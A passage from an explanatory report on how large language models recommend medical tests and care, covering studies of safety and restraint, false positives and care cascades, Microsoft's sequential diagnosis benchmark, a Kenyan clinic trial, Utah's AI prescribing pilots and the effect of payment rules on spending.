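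The researchers also changed some LLMs' instructions. One prompt asked for no more than five recommendations unless more were necessary, and told the LLM to avoid harm at all costs. Another asked it to maximize benefit while minimizing harm. When prompting lowered Restraint, GPT-5's answers became safer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's became less safe. GPT-5 had been restrained to begin with, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash's Restraint was already relatively low.

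How an instruction to be thrifty, like those in the cost study, affects safety seems to depend on how much the LLM recommended before, so the same wording could make one product safer and another less safe. The cost study has no ratings of individual orders, so NOHARM can't show where Aran's systems stood on the curve.

The average number of recommended actions per case ranged from 5.1 to 14.4 across LLMs and had no significant relationship with the number of harmful errors.

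All three scores can also improve together. In some setups, a second and third LLM reviewed the first one's plan and revised it to reduce harm. The five best three-model teams scored 8 percentage points higher on Safety than the five best single models. Teams that mixed models from different companies tended to do better on Completeness and Restraint as well.

### Doctors who answered the same questions

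The researchers also gave 30 of the 100 cases to ten internal medicine physicians, choosing the ones in each specialty where the average LLM had done best, worst and in between. Each physician answered ten cases and could search the internet and medical references but not use AI.

On Safety, the best LLM scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. The average LLM scored 15.6 points higher than the physicians on Completeness, but the two did not differ significantly on Restraint.

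The Completeness result supports the guideline check in Aran's study. Both suggest that LLMs identify needed care that doctors miss in a substantial minority of cases, although the two figures measure different things.

The result for Restraint is more surprising, given how much care the AI systems added in the cost study. But Restraint is a proportion, so a longer plan can score the same as a shorter one. A physician who recommends four appropriate actions and two uncertain ones has a Restraint of 67%, as does an LLM that recommends eight and four. The LLM's plan contains twice as much useful and doubtful care, and probably costs about twice as much.

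The setting could also explain the result. NOHARM's physicians had never met the patients and worked from text, as the LLMs did, which makes them close to the comparison group that the cost study lacked. Their answers hint that doctors reading a description also recommend a fair amount of doubtful care, but ten doctors are too few to show that doctors and LLMs are equally restrained.

### Extra tests that have no defense

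Other research has found extra care that is hard to justify. Pursuit's *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* describes a test of ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT and DeepSeek on simulated patients with a known correct response. A young patient who wheezed during exercise, for example, should have received an asthma diagnosis and suitable inhalers. The chatbots were better than doctors at diagnosis, but they recommended unnecessary tests in more than 90% of cases and inappropriate drugs in more than half. For asthma, they sometimes recommended antibiotics or a CT scan.

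Here the researchers had decided in advance what each patient needed, so the extra care is much easier to call waste than in Aran's study. The simulated patients also had clear-cut problems, unlike the cases in NOHARM. Extra care is more likely to help when a case is difficult, and an LLM that adds tests to every plan will waste most of them on easy cases.

### Why most positive results can be false

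A test on a healthy person can do harm even if the test itself is a harmless blood draw, because the result may be wrong. Imagine a disease that affects one in every 1,000 people without symptoms. A blood test detects 90% of the people who have it (the test's sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). If an AI system recommends the test for 10,000 such people and all of them have it, the results would be:

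| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 9 | 500 | 509 |
| Negative result | 1 | 9,490 | 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 509 people with a positive result (1.8%) are ill, even though the test isn't a bad one. There are so many healthy people that a 5% error rate among them produces far more positive results than the disease does.

For a disease with probability *p*, the chance that a positive result is correct is

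(sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If a doctor instead orders the same test only for patients whose symptoms suggest the disease, and 20% of them have it, then out of 10,000 patients, 1,800 would have a true positive result and 400 a false one. About 82% of the positive results would be correct. Whether the test is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on who gets it. The AI systems added much of their testing in visits where the physician had ordered no tests, presumably because the physician often thought serious disease was unlikely.

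The recommended cost covers only the start of this process. If the blood test costs $20, testing 10,000 people costs $200,000. If everyone who tests positive then has a $300 scan, the scans add about $153,000. The total is roughly $39,000 for each of the nine patients found, before any treatment. That could still be worth spending if the disease is deadly and early treatment cures it. If early treatment makes no difference, 500 healthy people have been frightened and scanned with no benefit to anyone.

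Ordering several measurements together increases the chance of a false alarm. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a measurement so that about 95% of healthy people fall inside it. If the 14 measurements in the metabolic panel were independent, a healthy person would have a 51% chance of at least one abnormal result. The true figure is lower because some measurements rise and fall together, and doctors ignore many slightly abnormal results. Still, doctors who order the panel for healthy patients should expect to have to explain an abnormal result fairly often.

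### Incidental findings and the care that follows

An accurate test can also lead to unnecessary care. An *incidental finding* is something a test reveals while the doctor is looking for something else. For example, a scan for neck pain may show a small lump in the thyroid gland. The lump is real, so this is not a false positive, but most such lumps never cause trouble. The patient may still have an ultrasound, a needle biopsy and perhaps surgery, each with costs and risks.

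Researchers call this kind of sequence a *care cascade*. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019) measured these cascades in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram for Cataract Surgery*. Cataract surgery is brief and low-risk, and a routine electrocardiogram beforehand does little for the patient. The researchers used Medicare records to compare people who had the test with similar people who did not, and counted the further tests, visits, treatments and new diagnoses that might have resulted from it.

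Patients who had the electrocardiogram had 5 to 11 additional events per 100 patients. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that the follow-on care cost Medicare up to $35 million a year, compared with about $3.3 million for the electrocardiograms themselves. Some patients who had the test may have been less healthy to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect. The ten-to-one ratio also depends on the electrocardiogram being very cheap, so it shouldn't be applied to the tests in the AI plans.

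The price of an added test can be a poor measure of its consequences. Five blood tests at $59 could cost more than a $200 scan if they more often lead to further care. NOHARM captures such sequences poorly because its raters mostly judged each action separately. A rater could mark down a blood test because it might lead to a biopsy, but only if the rater thought that far ahead.

### Judging the added orders

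Researchers could use the cost study's data for a better test than comparing total costs. A panel of physicians could rate every order in both sets of plans on a scale like NOHARM's, without knowing whether a physician or an AI system wrote it. The researchers would then add up the Medicare prices of the orders in each category. If the AI plans added $257 a visit, $60 of that might be for appropriate care, $150 for uncertain care and $47 for inappropriate care. The panel should also rate what each set of plans left out.

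The uncertain orders would be the hardest to judge. Raters who ignore money can't decide whether a small chance of benefit is worth $10 or $500, so these orders would need a separate comparison of expected benefit with cost, including the cost of follow-on care.

A panel that reads only the notes would also lack what the physician learned by meeting the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* avoids this problem because its judges had treated the same patients. A similar study could run the AI systems on new visits and ask the treating physician, on the same day, about each order they added. The physician might say that the patient had already had the test, or that it was a good idea.

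The most convincing evidence would come from a randomized trial, because physicians are not impartial judges of their own omissions. Whenever an AI system recommended a test that the physician had not ordered, researchers would randomly assign the patient to get it or not. They would then follow both groups for a year or more, recording useful diagnoses, false alarms, further procedures and changes in health. Counting changes in treatment would not be enough, since a false positive can also change treatment.

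Such a trial would work best for common conditions like diabetes. If a disease affects one in 1,000 patients, a trial of 10,000 would include only about ten people who have it, five in each group. To evaluate tests for diseases this rare, researchers would have to combine the tests' known error rates with separate evidence on whether early treatment helps.

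## AI systems that had to count the cost of tests

In the cost study, an AI system could add a test to a plan without giving anything up. Other researchers have charged LLMs for each test, or limited their time or choices, so that ordering everything was a poor strategy.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They built a benchmark from 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 as challenges for its readers. Doctors and AI systems had to diagnose each case, and the benchmark kept a running total of their spending.

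### A published case, revealed piece by piece

Each case starts with two or three sentences. One case describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat, swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, which antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or AI system can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order a test, or commit to a final diagnosis.

An LLM called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals only what each question or test would show. Orders must be specific, so a player who wants a complete blood count has to ask for that, not for "blood work".

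Players often requested tests that the published case did not mention. At first the Gatekeeper answered that the result was not available, which revealed that the request was off track. The researchers changed it to invent a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. An unnecessary test therefore produced an unremarkable result and a charge, much as it would in a hospital. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers and flagged eight as possible problems, but found none that gave away the diagnosis.

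Another LLM then compares the player's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

The price of a case is the cost of doctor's visits plus the cost of tests. Each round of questions counts as a visit and costs $300. Ordering a test ends the visit, so further questions start a new one. Software matches the tests to billing codes and looks up their prices in a large US health system's 2023 price list. A player who asks some questions, orders $100 of blood tests, asks more questions and orders a $900 scan would spend $1,600, including $600 for two visits.

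These are not Medicare rates, and the cost study left out the price of the visit, so the dollar amounts in the two studies aren't comparable. The benchmark also doesn't allow referrals to specialists, although referrals made up about half of the cost study's gap.

### Five roles for one model

The researchers tested ordinary LLMs with a short prompt that never mentioned cost and told them to ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis. They also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, which has a single LLM play five doctors on a panel:

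| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Ranks the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best distinguish between those diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Proposes cheaper tests that would be equally informative and vetoes expensive ones unlikely to help |
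| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent |

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. In the version with a budget, the panel sees the estimated price of its order and the total so far, and can cancel tests before paying for them.

For example, the panel saved money in the case of a patient who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had secretly drunk hand sanitizer. With the short prompt, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel, using the same model, considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test supported this, and the total cost was $795.

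### What each diagnosis cost

For comparison, 21 physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through the 56 most recent cases. On average they asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case. The AI results below cover all 304 cases.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
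| o3, short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in the orchestrator, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in the orchestrator, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in several orchestrated panels at once | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With the short prompt, o3 spent 2.6 times as much as the physicians, not far from the cost study's ratio of 3.2, even though o3 could question the patient and the cost study's systems could not.

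o3 spent more, but it was also right about four times as often as the physicians. Among the ordinary LLMs, the more accurate ones also tended to order more tests. Nori and colleagues describe the weaker models' low spending as a false economy, because those models considered too few diagnoses and never ordered the tests that would have identified the correct one.

The orchestrator cut most of the cost without reducing accuracy. It lowered o3's costs by 40% without a budget, and adding a budget roughly halved what remained. Without a budget, the saving was statistically significant, but the small gain in accuracy was not. Running the LLM cost only about 15 cents a case, so almost all the cost came from visits and tests.

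These results don't show how much of the saving required a panel of five. The short prompt did not mention money, so the comparison combines the effect of the panel with the effect of being asked to economize. A fairer baseline for the orchestrator would have been o3 with one added sentence about cost, since instructions alone made the plans in the cost study much cheaper.

### Hard cases and doctors without their books

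The physicians' score of 20% is weak evidence of how well they do in their ordinary work. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive, and the diagnoses include conditions that most doctors never see. All 21 physicians were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist.

The researchers also barred them from using search engines, AI or other outside sources because the published answers are online. This was sensible, but it removed help that doctors have every day.

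The physicians' costs also need an adjustment, because the physicians ordered tests one at a time while the AI systems ordered them in batches. When the researchers made the orchestrator order tests one at a time on the same 56 cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% but its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. Seeing each result before choosing the next test saves money, so the physicians might have spent more if they had ordered in batches.

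The LLMs in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. On October 22, 2026, *Science* published newer results, which EconoTimes summarizes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). This time some physicians could use textbooks and online references, and the researchers added a set of more typical emergency department cases.

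| Cases | Orchestrator | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| Journal cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

Access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points, so the original restriction had lowered it substantially. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, using the fairer comparison. The system's advantage was smaller still on the more typical cases. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the orchestrator's gains depend heavily on the underlying LLM and remain limited in emergencies.

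According to EconoTimes, a cost-optimized version got 81% of the journal cases right at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems. The Korean article *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026) reports Microsoft's figure as one-third to one-half of existing systems' costs. Both comparisons are with other AI systems, so they don't show whether the new version would spend less than a physician.

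Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the orchestrator finds disease in people who have none. This is the bigger problem for anyone worried about routine care, because a system could do very well on this benchmark and still order blood tests for every patient with a cold.

Microsoft plans to test the orchestrator by having real patients interact with it at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently.

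### The same panel on other patients

A cost-conscious panel did not always save money. *GraphDx* (2026) tested Microsoft's orchestrator with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on cases drawn from the MedQA exam questions. The model ordered an average of $1,062 in tests per case on its own and $2,460, or 2.3 times as much, inside the orchestrator.

On cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, the orchestrator spent $1,497 per case, compared with $340 for the rival system that *GraphDx* proposes. That system uses a map of medical knowledge to decide which test would be most useful. *GraphDx* attributes the orchestrator's higher costs to uncontrolled exploration. The exact figures deserve some caution because the study was promoting a competitor and the orchestrator's costs depend a lot on whether it has a budget.

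*CDPR* (2026) found something similar. Debate among several LLMs raised the cost of examinations because each round reopened the case and tended to produce requests for more confirmation. A single small model trained to weigh costs had the highest average accuracy and the lowest average examination cost across three sets of patients. On the hardest set, though, a larger model that ordered more tests was more accurate, at 34% versus 30%.

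*CDPR* also reports that earlier training on medical text did not carry over to choosing examinations. This could help explain why the care recommended by the four medical systems in the cost study was no cheaper than the care recommended by the general-purpose ones, since knowing when to stop testing seems to be a partly separate skill from knowing what a test is for.

Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), general-purpose LLMs such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to gather more evidence before committing to a diagnosis. A much smaller model trained for the task often stopped sooner, and its accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 95.2% to 96.6% for the large commercial models.

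### Training a model to choose tests

In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself instead of adding a panel around it. They turned 2,896 published case reports into exercises in which a model receives the patient's complaint, history and examination, then orders tests over several turns. If the report includes a test, the model gets the result. Otherwise, it is told only that the test is unavailable.

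The researchers first trained a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, on worked examples from other LLMs. They then let it practice and rewarded its attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. A correct diagnosis earned one point. The model could earn up to 0.4 points more for its choice of tests:

test reward = useful documented tests ordered ÷ all tests that were ordered, documented or both

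A "documented" test is one in the case report, and it counted as useful if the model's leading diagnosis did not move further from the correct one after the result. If a report documents ten tests and the model orders three of them, all useful, the reward is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3 points. If the model also orders two tests that aren't in the report, the reward falls to 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25.

This reward did not include price, but pointless tests lowered it slightly. The model could also order only one test per turn, for at most eight turns, so each unnecessary test used up a scarce turn. It was told that a focused investigation usually takes two to four tests.

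Afterward, the researchers used Medicare's 2025 fee schedules to price the tests for 100 patients with rare diseases. The last column below shows the average cost divided by the average number of turns.

| Model | Correct | Average turns | Cost per case | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 46% | 3.02 | $841 | $278 |
| The same model after training | 70% | 4.14 | $1,011 | $244 |
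| OpenAI's o3-mini | 62% | 4.12 | $1,162 | $282 |

Training raised the model's cost per case by 20% because the trained model investigated for longer, not because its individual choices were more expensive. After one turn, it had spent an average of $264, compared with $352 for the untrained model, and it remained cheaper through the fourth turn. The untrained model's total was lower largely because it stopped early, often with the wrong answer.

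Across the 100 patients, the trained model's tests cost about $17,000 more and led to 24 more correct diagnoses, or roughly $700 for each additional one. That looks like good value if the disease is serious and treatable, although the experiment did not track treatment.

The trained model also cost 13% less than o3-mini and was more accurate. This comparison is less reliable, because o3-mini's score of 62% matches its result in an earlier round of testing, where a different prompt let models order several tests per turn. No physicians took part in the cost comparison, so it can't show whether a doctor would have spent less than $1,011.

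A low bill can still include wasteful tests, and an earlier part of the study examined waste more directly. A clinician reviewed the tests that three models ordered for 100 patients, without knowing which model had ordered them. The clinician judged 49% of the tests from a small medical model to be redundant, and 36% of those from o3-mini. After Hsu and colleagues trained the small model on their examples, its redundant share fell to 18%, and the share judged appropriate rose from 40% to 67%. One reviewer's opinion is limited evidence, but the fall in redundant tests is large enough to take seriously.

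*MedAction* also suggests a possible explanation for the routine blood tests in the cost study. Without a setting that encouraged variety during training, the model gradually came to order the same common panels whatever was wrong with the patient. This shows that training can produce such a pattern, though no one has shown that commercial systems acquired their standard list of blood tests this way.

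### Five minutes for prevention

A time limit can have the same effect as a price. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* repeated, with seven LLMs, a 2017 survey of 137 primary care physicians. Both groups considered two middle-aged patients with several risk factors, including smoking, obesity and high blood pressure. In one version, the doctor had a 40-minute visit. In the other, the patient had come about something else and only five minutes remained for prevention.

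Each respondent chose from a fixed list of services that national guidelines already recommended, 13 for one patient and 12 for the other. They rated how likely they were to discuss each service at that visit, then picked and ranked the three most important.

The LLMs ranked the services much as the physicians did. The average rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The researchers had told each LLM to answer as a particular kind of physician following the guidelines of May 2017, which probably brought the answers closer together.

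The effect of the time limit is more relevant to cost. Nothing stopped a respondent from rating all 13 services as likely, and in the long visit most came close. Counting the physicians and the seven LLMs as eight groups, the median number of services rated likely was:

| | 40-minute visit | Five minutes for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| First patient, 13 services | 11.5 | 4 |
| Second patient, 12 services | 9 | 4 |

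The shorter lists were also better chosen. The median benefit per selected service rose from 1.10 to 1.42 years of life for the first patient and from 1.33 to 1.76 for the second. But all the services were worth having, so dropping seven of them gave up a lot of benefit. A doctor could presumably have covered the rest at a later visit.

The LLMs sometimes dropped the wrong things. Where physicians disagreed about advice on diet, exercise or weight, 38% of the physicians rated it as likely, compared with 9% of the simulated physicians. Such advice takes time but requires no test, so neglecting it would not have raised the bill.

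The study shows that LLMs can set priorities when time is short. It can't show whether they avoid wasteful care, because the list contained no wasteful options and the LLMs could not add any.

### A habit that the task can change

The o3 results are the clearest evidence that changing a model's instructions can reduce overspending. Costs were $7,850 per case under one set of instructions and $2,396 under another, with almost the same accuracy.

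Physicians also adjust their testing to the task. Those in Microsoft's experiment ordered about seven tests per patient because they had been given puzzling cases to diagnose, while most visits in the cost study led to no tests. Doctors make this adjustment without being told to. It is still unclear whether an LLM can recognize an ordinary visit on its own or has to be told that tests cost money.

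The evidence so far suggests that today's LLMs usually need to be told or trained to consider the cost of tests. Given an open request, they tend to gather more information than they need, and the *GraphDx* results show that even a panel with a member assigned to control costs can still overspend on unfamiliar cases. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system that kept costs low on a benchmark will do the same in its clinics.

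Nearly all the savings described here also came from choosing better tests for sick people, which is a different skill from avoiding tests for people who need none. Microsoft could measure the second skill by adding patients with colds, strained backs and tension headaches to its benchmark, charging for every test as before, and counting reassurance without tests as a correct answer.

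## When recommended care becomes spending

An AI system's extra recommendations cost nothing until a clinician orders them, the patient goes through with them and somebody pays. A simple formula turns the $217 cost gap into an estimate of actual spending:

added spending = visits × share in which clinicians consult AI × share of the extra recommended cost that they order × cost gap

Suppose a group of clinics handles 1 million visits a year. Its clinicians ask an AI system for a plan in 50% of them and order 10% of the extra care, measured by price. These values are hypothetical, and they give

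1,000,000 × 50% × 10% × $217 = $10.85 million

At the cost study's averages, the physicians' own plans for those visits would have cost $97 million, so using AI would have added about 11%.

### The share that clinicians order

A clinic can count its visits and use logs to measure how often its clinicians consult AI. In June 2026, about 700,000 clinicians asked OpenEvidence nearly 40 questions each, or roughly 28 million in all. Americans make about a billion visits to doctors' offices a year, or 83 million a month. If every question had concerned a different visit, clinicians would have used the tool in about a third of visits. But only a third of physicians' questions dealt with treatment and management, and a question about a single dose doesn't produce a plan full of extra tests. For whole care plans, 50% is probably well above current use.

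The cost gap is also uncertain. The illustrative corrections for omitted orders and conditional tests, which reduced the ratio from 3.2 to 1.9, would shrink the gap from $217 to about $115 and roughly halve the added spending.

The share of the extra care that clinicians order is by far the least known term. It could be anything from zero to 100%, and the result changes in proportion:

| Share of the extra cost ordered | Added spending |
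|---|---|
| 0% | $0 |
| 1% | $1.1 million |
| 10% | $10.9 million |
| 50% | $54.3 million |
| 100% | $108.5 million |

The share could even be negative, if clinicians dropped more orders than they added after reading the AI's advice.

Counting orders would be a poor way to measure how much recommended care becomes spending. A physician who accepted the five blood tests in the AI's plan for the accountant but not the neurology referral would have ordered five of the six priced items but added only 30% of the extra cost.

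The formula also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of visits, but patients' own use of chatbots can change it. A March 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, found that 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, according to Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients* (2026). The article also describes two patients who told their cardiologist, Haider Warraich, that ChatGPT had prompted them to seek care. One turned out to have had a heart attack. Such a visit adds to spending but is worth the money.

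### What clinicians in Kenya ordered

The best evidence on what clinicians do with an LLM's advice comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The clinicians were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and see patients on their own.

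The researchers randomly gave 52 of the 103 officers access to AI Consult, a tool inside the clinics' record system. The other 51 used the same system without it. As an officer typed, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the notes and automatically offered guidance on diagnosis and treatment, which the officer could accept or ignore. The model was instructed to follow Kenyan guidelines.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also looked at several specific decisions:

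| Decision | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for patients with a fever | 76% | 79% |
| Diabetes test for patients classed as at risk | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Malaria test for patients given a malaria drug | 87% | 79% |
| Referral of young children assessed for malnutrition to a nutritionist | 34% | 29% |

None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance, and the malaria row covers only 59 patients. Still, there is no sign here of an increase like the one in the cost study, where the tests in the AI plans cost two and a half times as much as those in the physicians' plans.

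Spending on almost every type of drug was similar in the two groups. The exception was antibiotics, which cost about 15 cents less per patient in the AI group after statistical adjustment. Running the LLM cost 4 cents per patient, so the tool may have saved about 11 cents, before counting the cost of installing and maintaining it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence.

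The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* credits the saving to more cost-conscious prescribing. Agweyu and colleagues are less sure, suggesting that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, but also that the spending analysis may have detected a small drop in prescribing because it included more patients.

The trial doesn't supply the missing term in the formula, because the researchers did not report the total cost of tests and referrals. The task was also different, since AI Consult commented on a clinician's work in progress, while the systems in the cost study wrote whole plans from scratch.

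The trial does show how often clinicians follow an LLM's warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued a red alert, its most serious kind, and found that the officers followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. If American doctors treated suggestions for extra tests the same way, they would order at least about a fifth of them, twice the share in the hypothetical calculation. But a red alert signals a possible mistake, which is harder to ignore than a suggested thyroid test, and some alerts presumably advised less care.

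Some of the added care was useful. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started treatment. The formula counts this referral as added spending, like any other referral.

### Trials that did not count orders

The Nigerian health workers in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* often changed their prescriptions after reading an LLM's feedback, but a changed prescription can cost more or less than the original.

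By contrast, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) tested whole management decisions but involved no real patients. The trial randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five written, American-style cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use ordinary references. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it.

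The researchers did not price the physicians' plans, and the scoring makes this result a poor guide to cost. Graders gave credit for correct answers and deducted nothing for wrong ones, so a physician could list an unnecessary test without losing points. A cap on the points for each question limited the reward for long lists, but longer answers still tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced GPT-4's estimated benefit from 6.5 percentage points to 3.7.

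No randomized trial appears to have measured the total price of the tests and referrals that American doctors order with and without an LLM's plan in front of them. AJMC, which covers managed care, quotes the economist Hannah Neprash as saying that "we don't know yet what AI will do to system-level health care spending".

### What a learned intermediary can do

Aran's team concluded that a clinician who has seen the patient must decide what to order. In the formula, this clinician keeps the ordering share below 100%. If a system placed its own orders and every patient went through with them, the hypothetical clinics would spend $108.5 million more, the "full excess" that the researchers warn about. Their conclusion is about how to use these systems, and in the passage quoted by TechTarget they write that the findings "do not argue against clinical AI".

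The term "learned intermediary" comes from American product liability law. A drug company can generally meet its duty to warn patients of a drug's risks by warning the doctors who prescribe it. This protection makes sense only if the doctor actually decides whether the drug suits the patient.

A clinician reviewing AI recommendations can accept too many of them, because agreeing to a suggested blood test takes one click, while rejecting it takes thought and perhaps an explanation. A doctor might also worry about how a rejected suggestion would look in court if the patient later turned out to be ill. A written AI recommendation would then be a new reason to practice defensive medicine in its original sense. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it.

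A clinician can also reject too much of the AI's advice. In the Kenyan trial, the experts rated 92% of the red-alert advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but judged that only 28% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were justified. A clinician who ignores nearly all the advice will keep spending down, but will also forgo needed tests like those that physicians missed in the cost study.

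Doctors and hospitals have little legal guidance. According to Owens and Bettelheim, legal experts consider malpractice and product liability laws a poor fit for AI, because a system's performance can vary between hospitals and how it works can be unclear. Some experts would make hospitals responsible for checking the systems they provide, but hospitals often lack the information to do that well.

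### An AI prescriber with a short list

Utah is trying a different safeguard. In October 2026, the state approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system writes patients' first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system may choose only from a short list of treatments. All of them are applied to the skin, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

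Patients must be at least 18. They answer a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles and receive a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, describes how physicians' involvement shrinks over three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at least four weeks) | First 100 | Two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
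| 2 (at least eight weeks) | Up to 500 | The AI system issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews every case afterward |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Even if none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

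By the third stage, hardly anyone reviews a recommendation before it becomes a prescription, so the ordering share is close to 100%. The short list of treatments the system can prescribe limits the cost instead. A system that can prescribe only acne creams and gels can't add a brain MRI or a panel of blood tests, however cautious it is.

Total spending could still rise if the app attracts many people who would otherwise have done nothing about their acne. At the introductory price of $4.99 a month, a year costs about $60. If a dermatologist's visit costs $140, the app would have to replace about 43 visits for every 100 users to break even, before the cost of medicine. It isn't known whether the app replaces that many visits, and a trial of prescribing accuracy won't measure it.

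An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, also uses a closed list. Its AI system can renew 191 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Still, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

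Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and says that the state does not endorse the technology. It also forbids the company, which removes most of the doctor's role, from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI system's output.

### Who gains from more care

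Payment rules will influence how much of an AI plan clinicians order. Under fee-for-service, a clinic with its own scanner earns money from each extra MRI. If an insurer pays the clinic a fixed amount per patient per year, the same scan is an expense. Fixed payment of this kind is one form of *value-based payment*, which rewards good results or low total costs rather than the number of services.

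In *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, Kocher, Zhao and Duffy expect AI to raise total costs and speed up their growth in the short to medium term. They blame fee-for-service payment and the few large companies that dominate hospital and insurance markets. They also expect substantial improvements in access and quality, and they think AI could slow cost growth if regulators changed what the system pays for. Their article is a thought exercise based on economics and industry practice, and it includes no measurements of AI's effect.

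In Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026), Kocher argues that AI makes any system more efficient, and that American health care is already efficient at producing billable services. Pearson (2026) of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which has assessed more than 60 digital health products, likewise finds that efficiency gains do not automatically lower costs.

If AI paperwork tools free an hour of a doctor's day, the doctor could use it to talk longer with patients or to see three more of them. Warraich asked what incentive a health system would have to choose the longer conversations. Seeing more patients would increase the number of visits in the formula, even if AI never recommended an unnecessary test.

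The main optimistic estimate comes from Sahni, Stein and colleagues in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*. They calculated that wider use of AI could save 5% to 10% of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. The estimate covers specific uses achievable within five years with existing technology, without reducing quality or access.

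Both positions could be right. Sahni and colleagues estimate what AI could save if organizations adopted it for those purposes, while Kocher and colleagues predict what organizations will do under current incentives. A hospital could use AI to cut its administrative costs, keep the savings, and order more scans, which would raise bills for insurers and patients.

I find the pessimistic forecast more convincing for the next few years, because hospitals have little reason to turn savings into lower prices. The cost study can't confirm this forecast about incentives, since none of its AI systems earned anything from the tests they recommended.

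### The same care at a higher price

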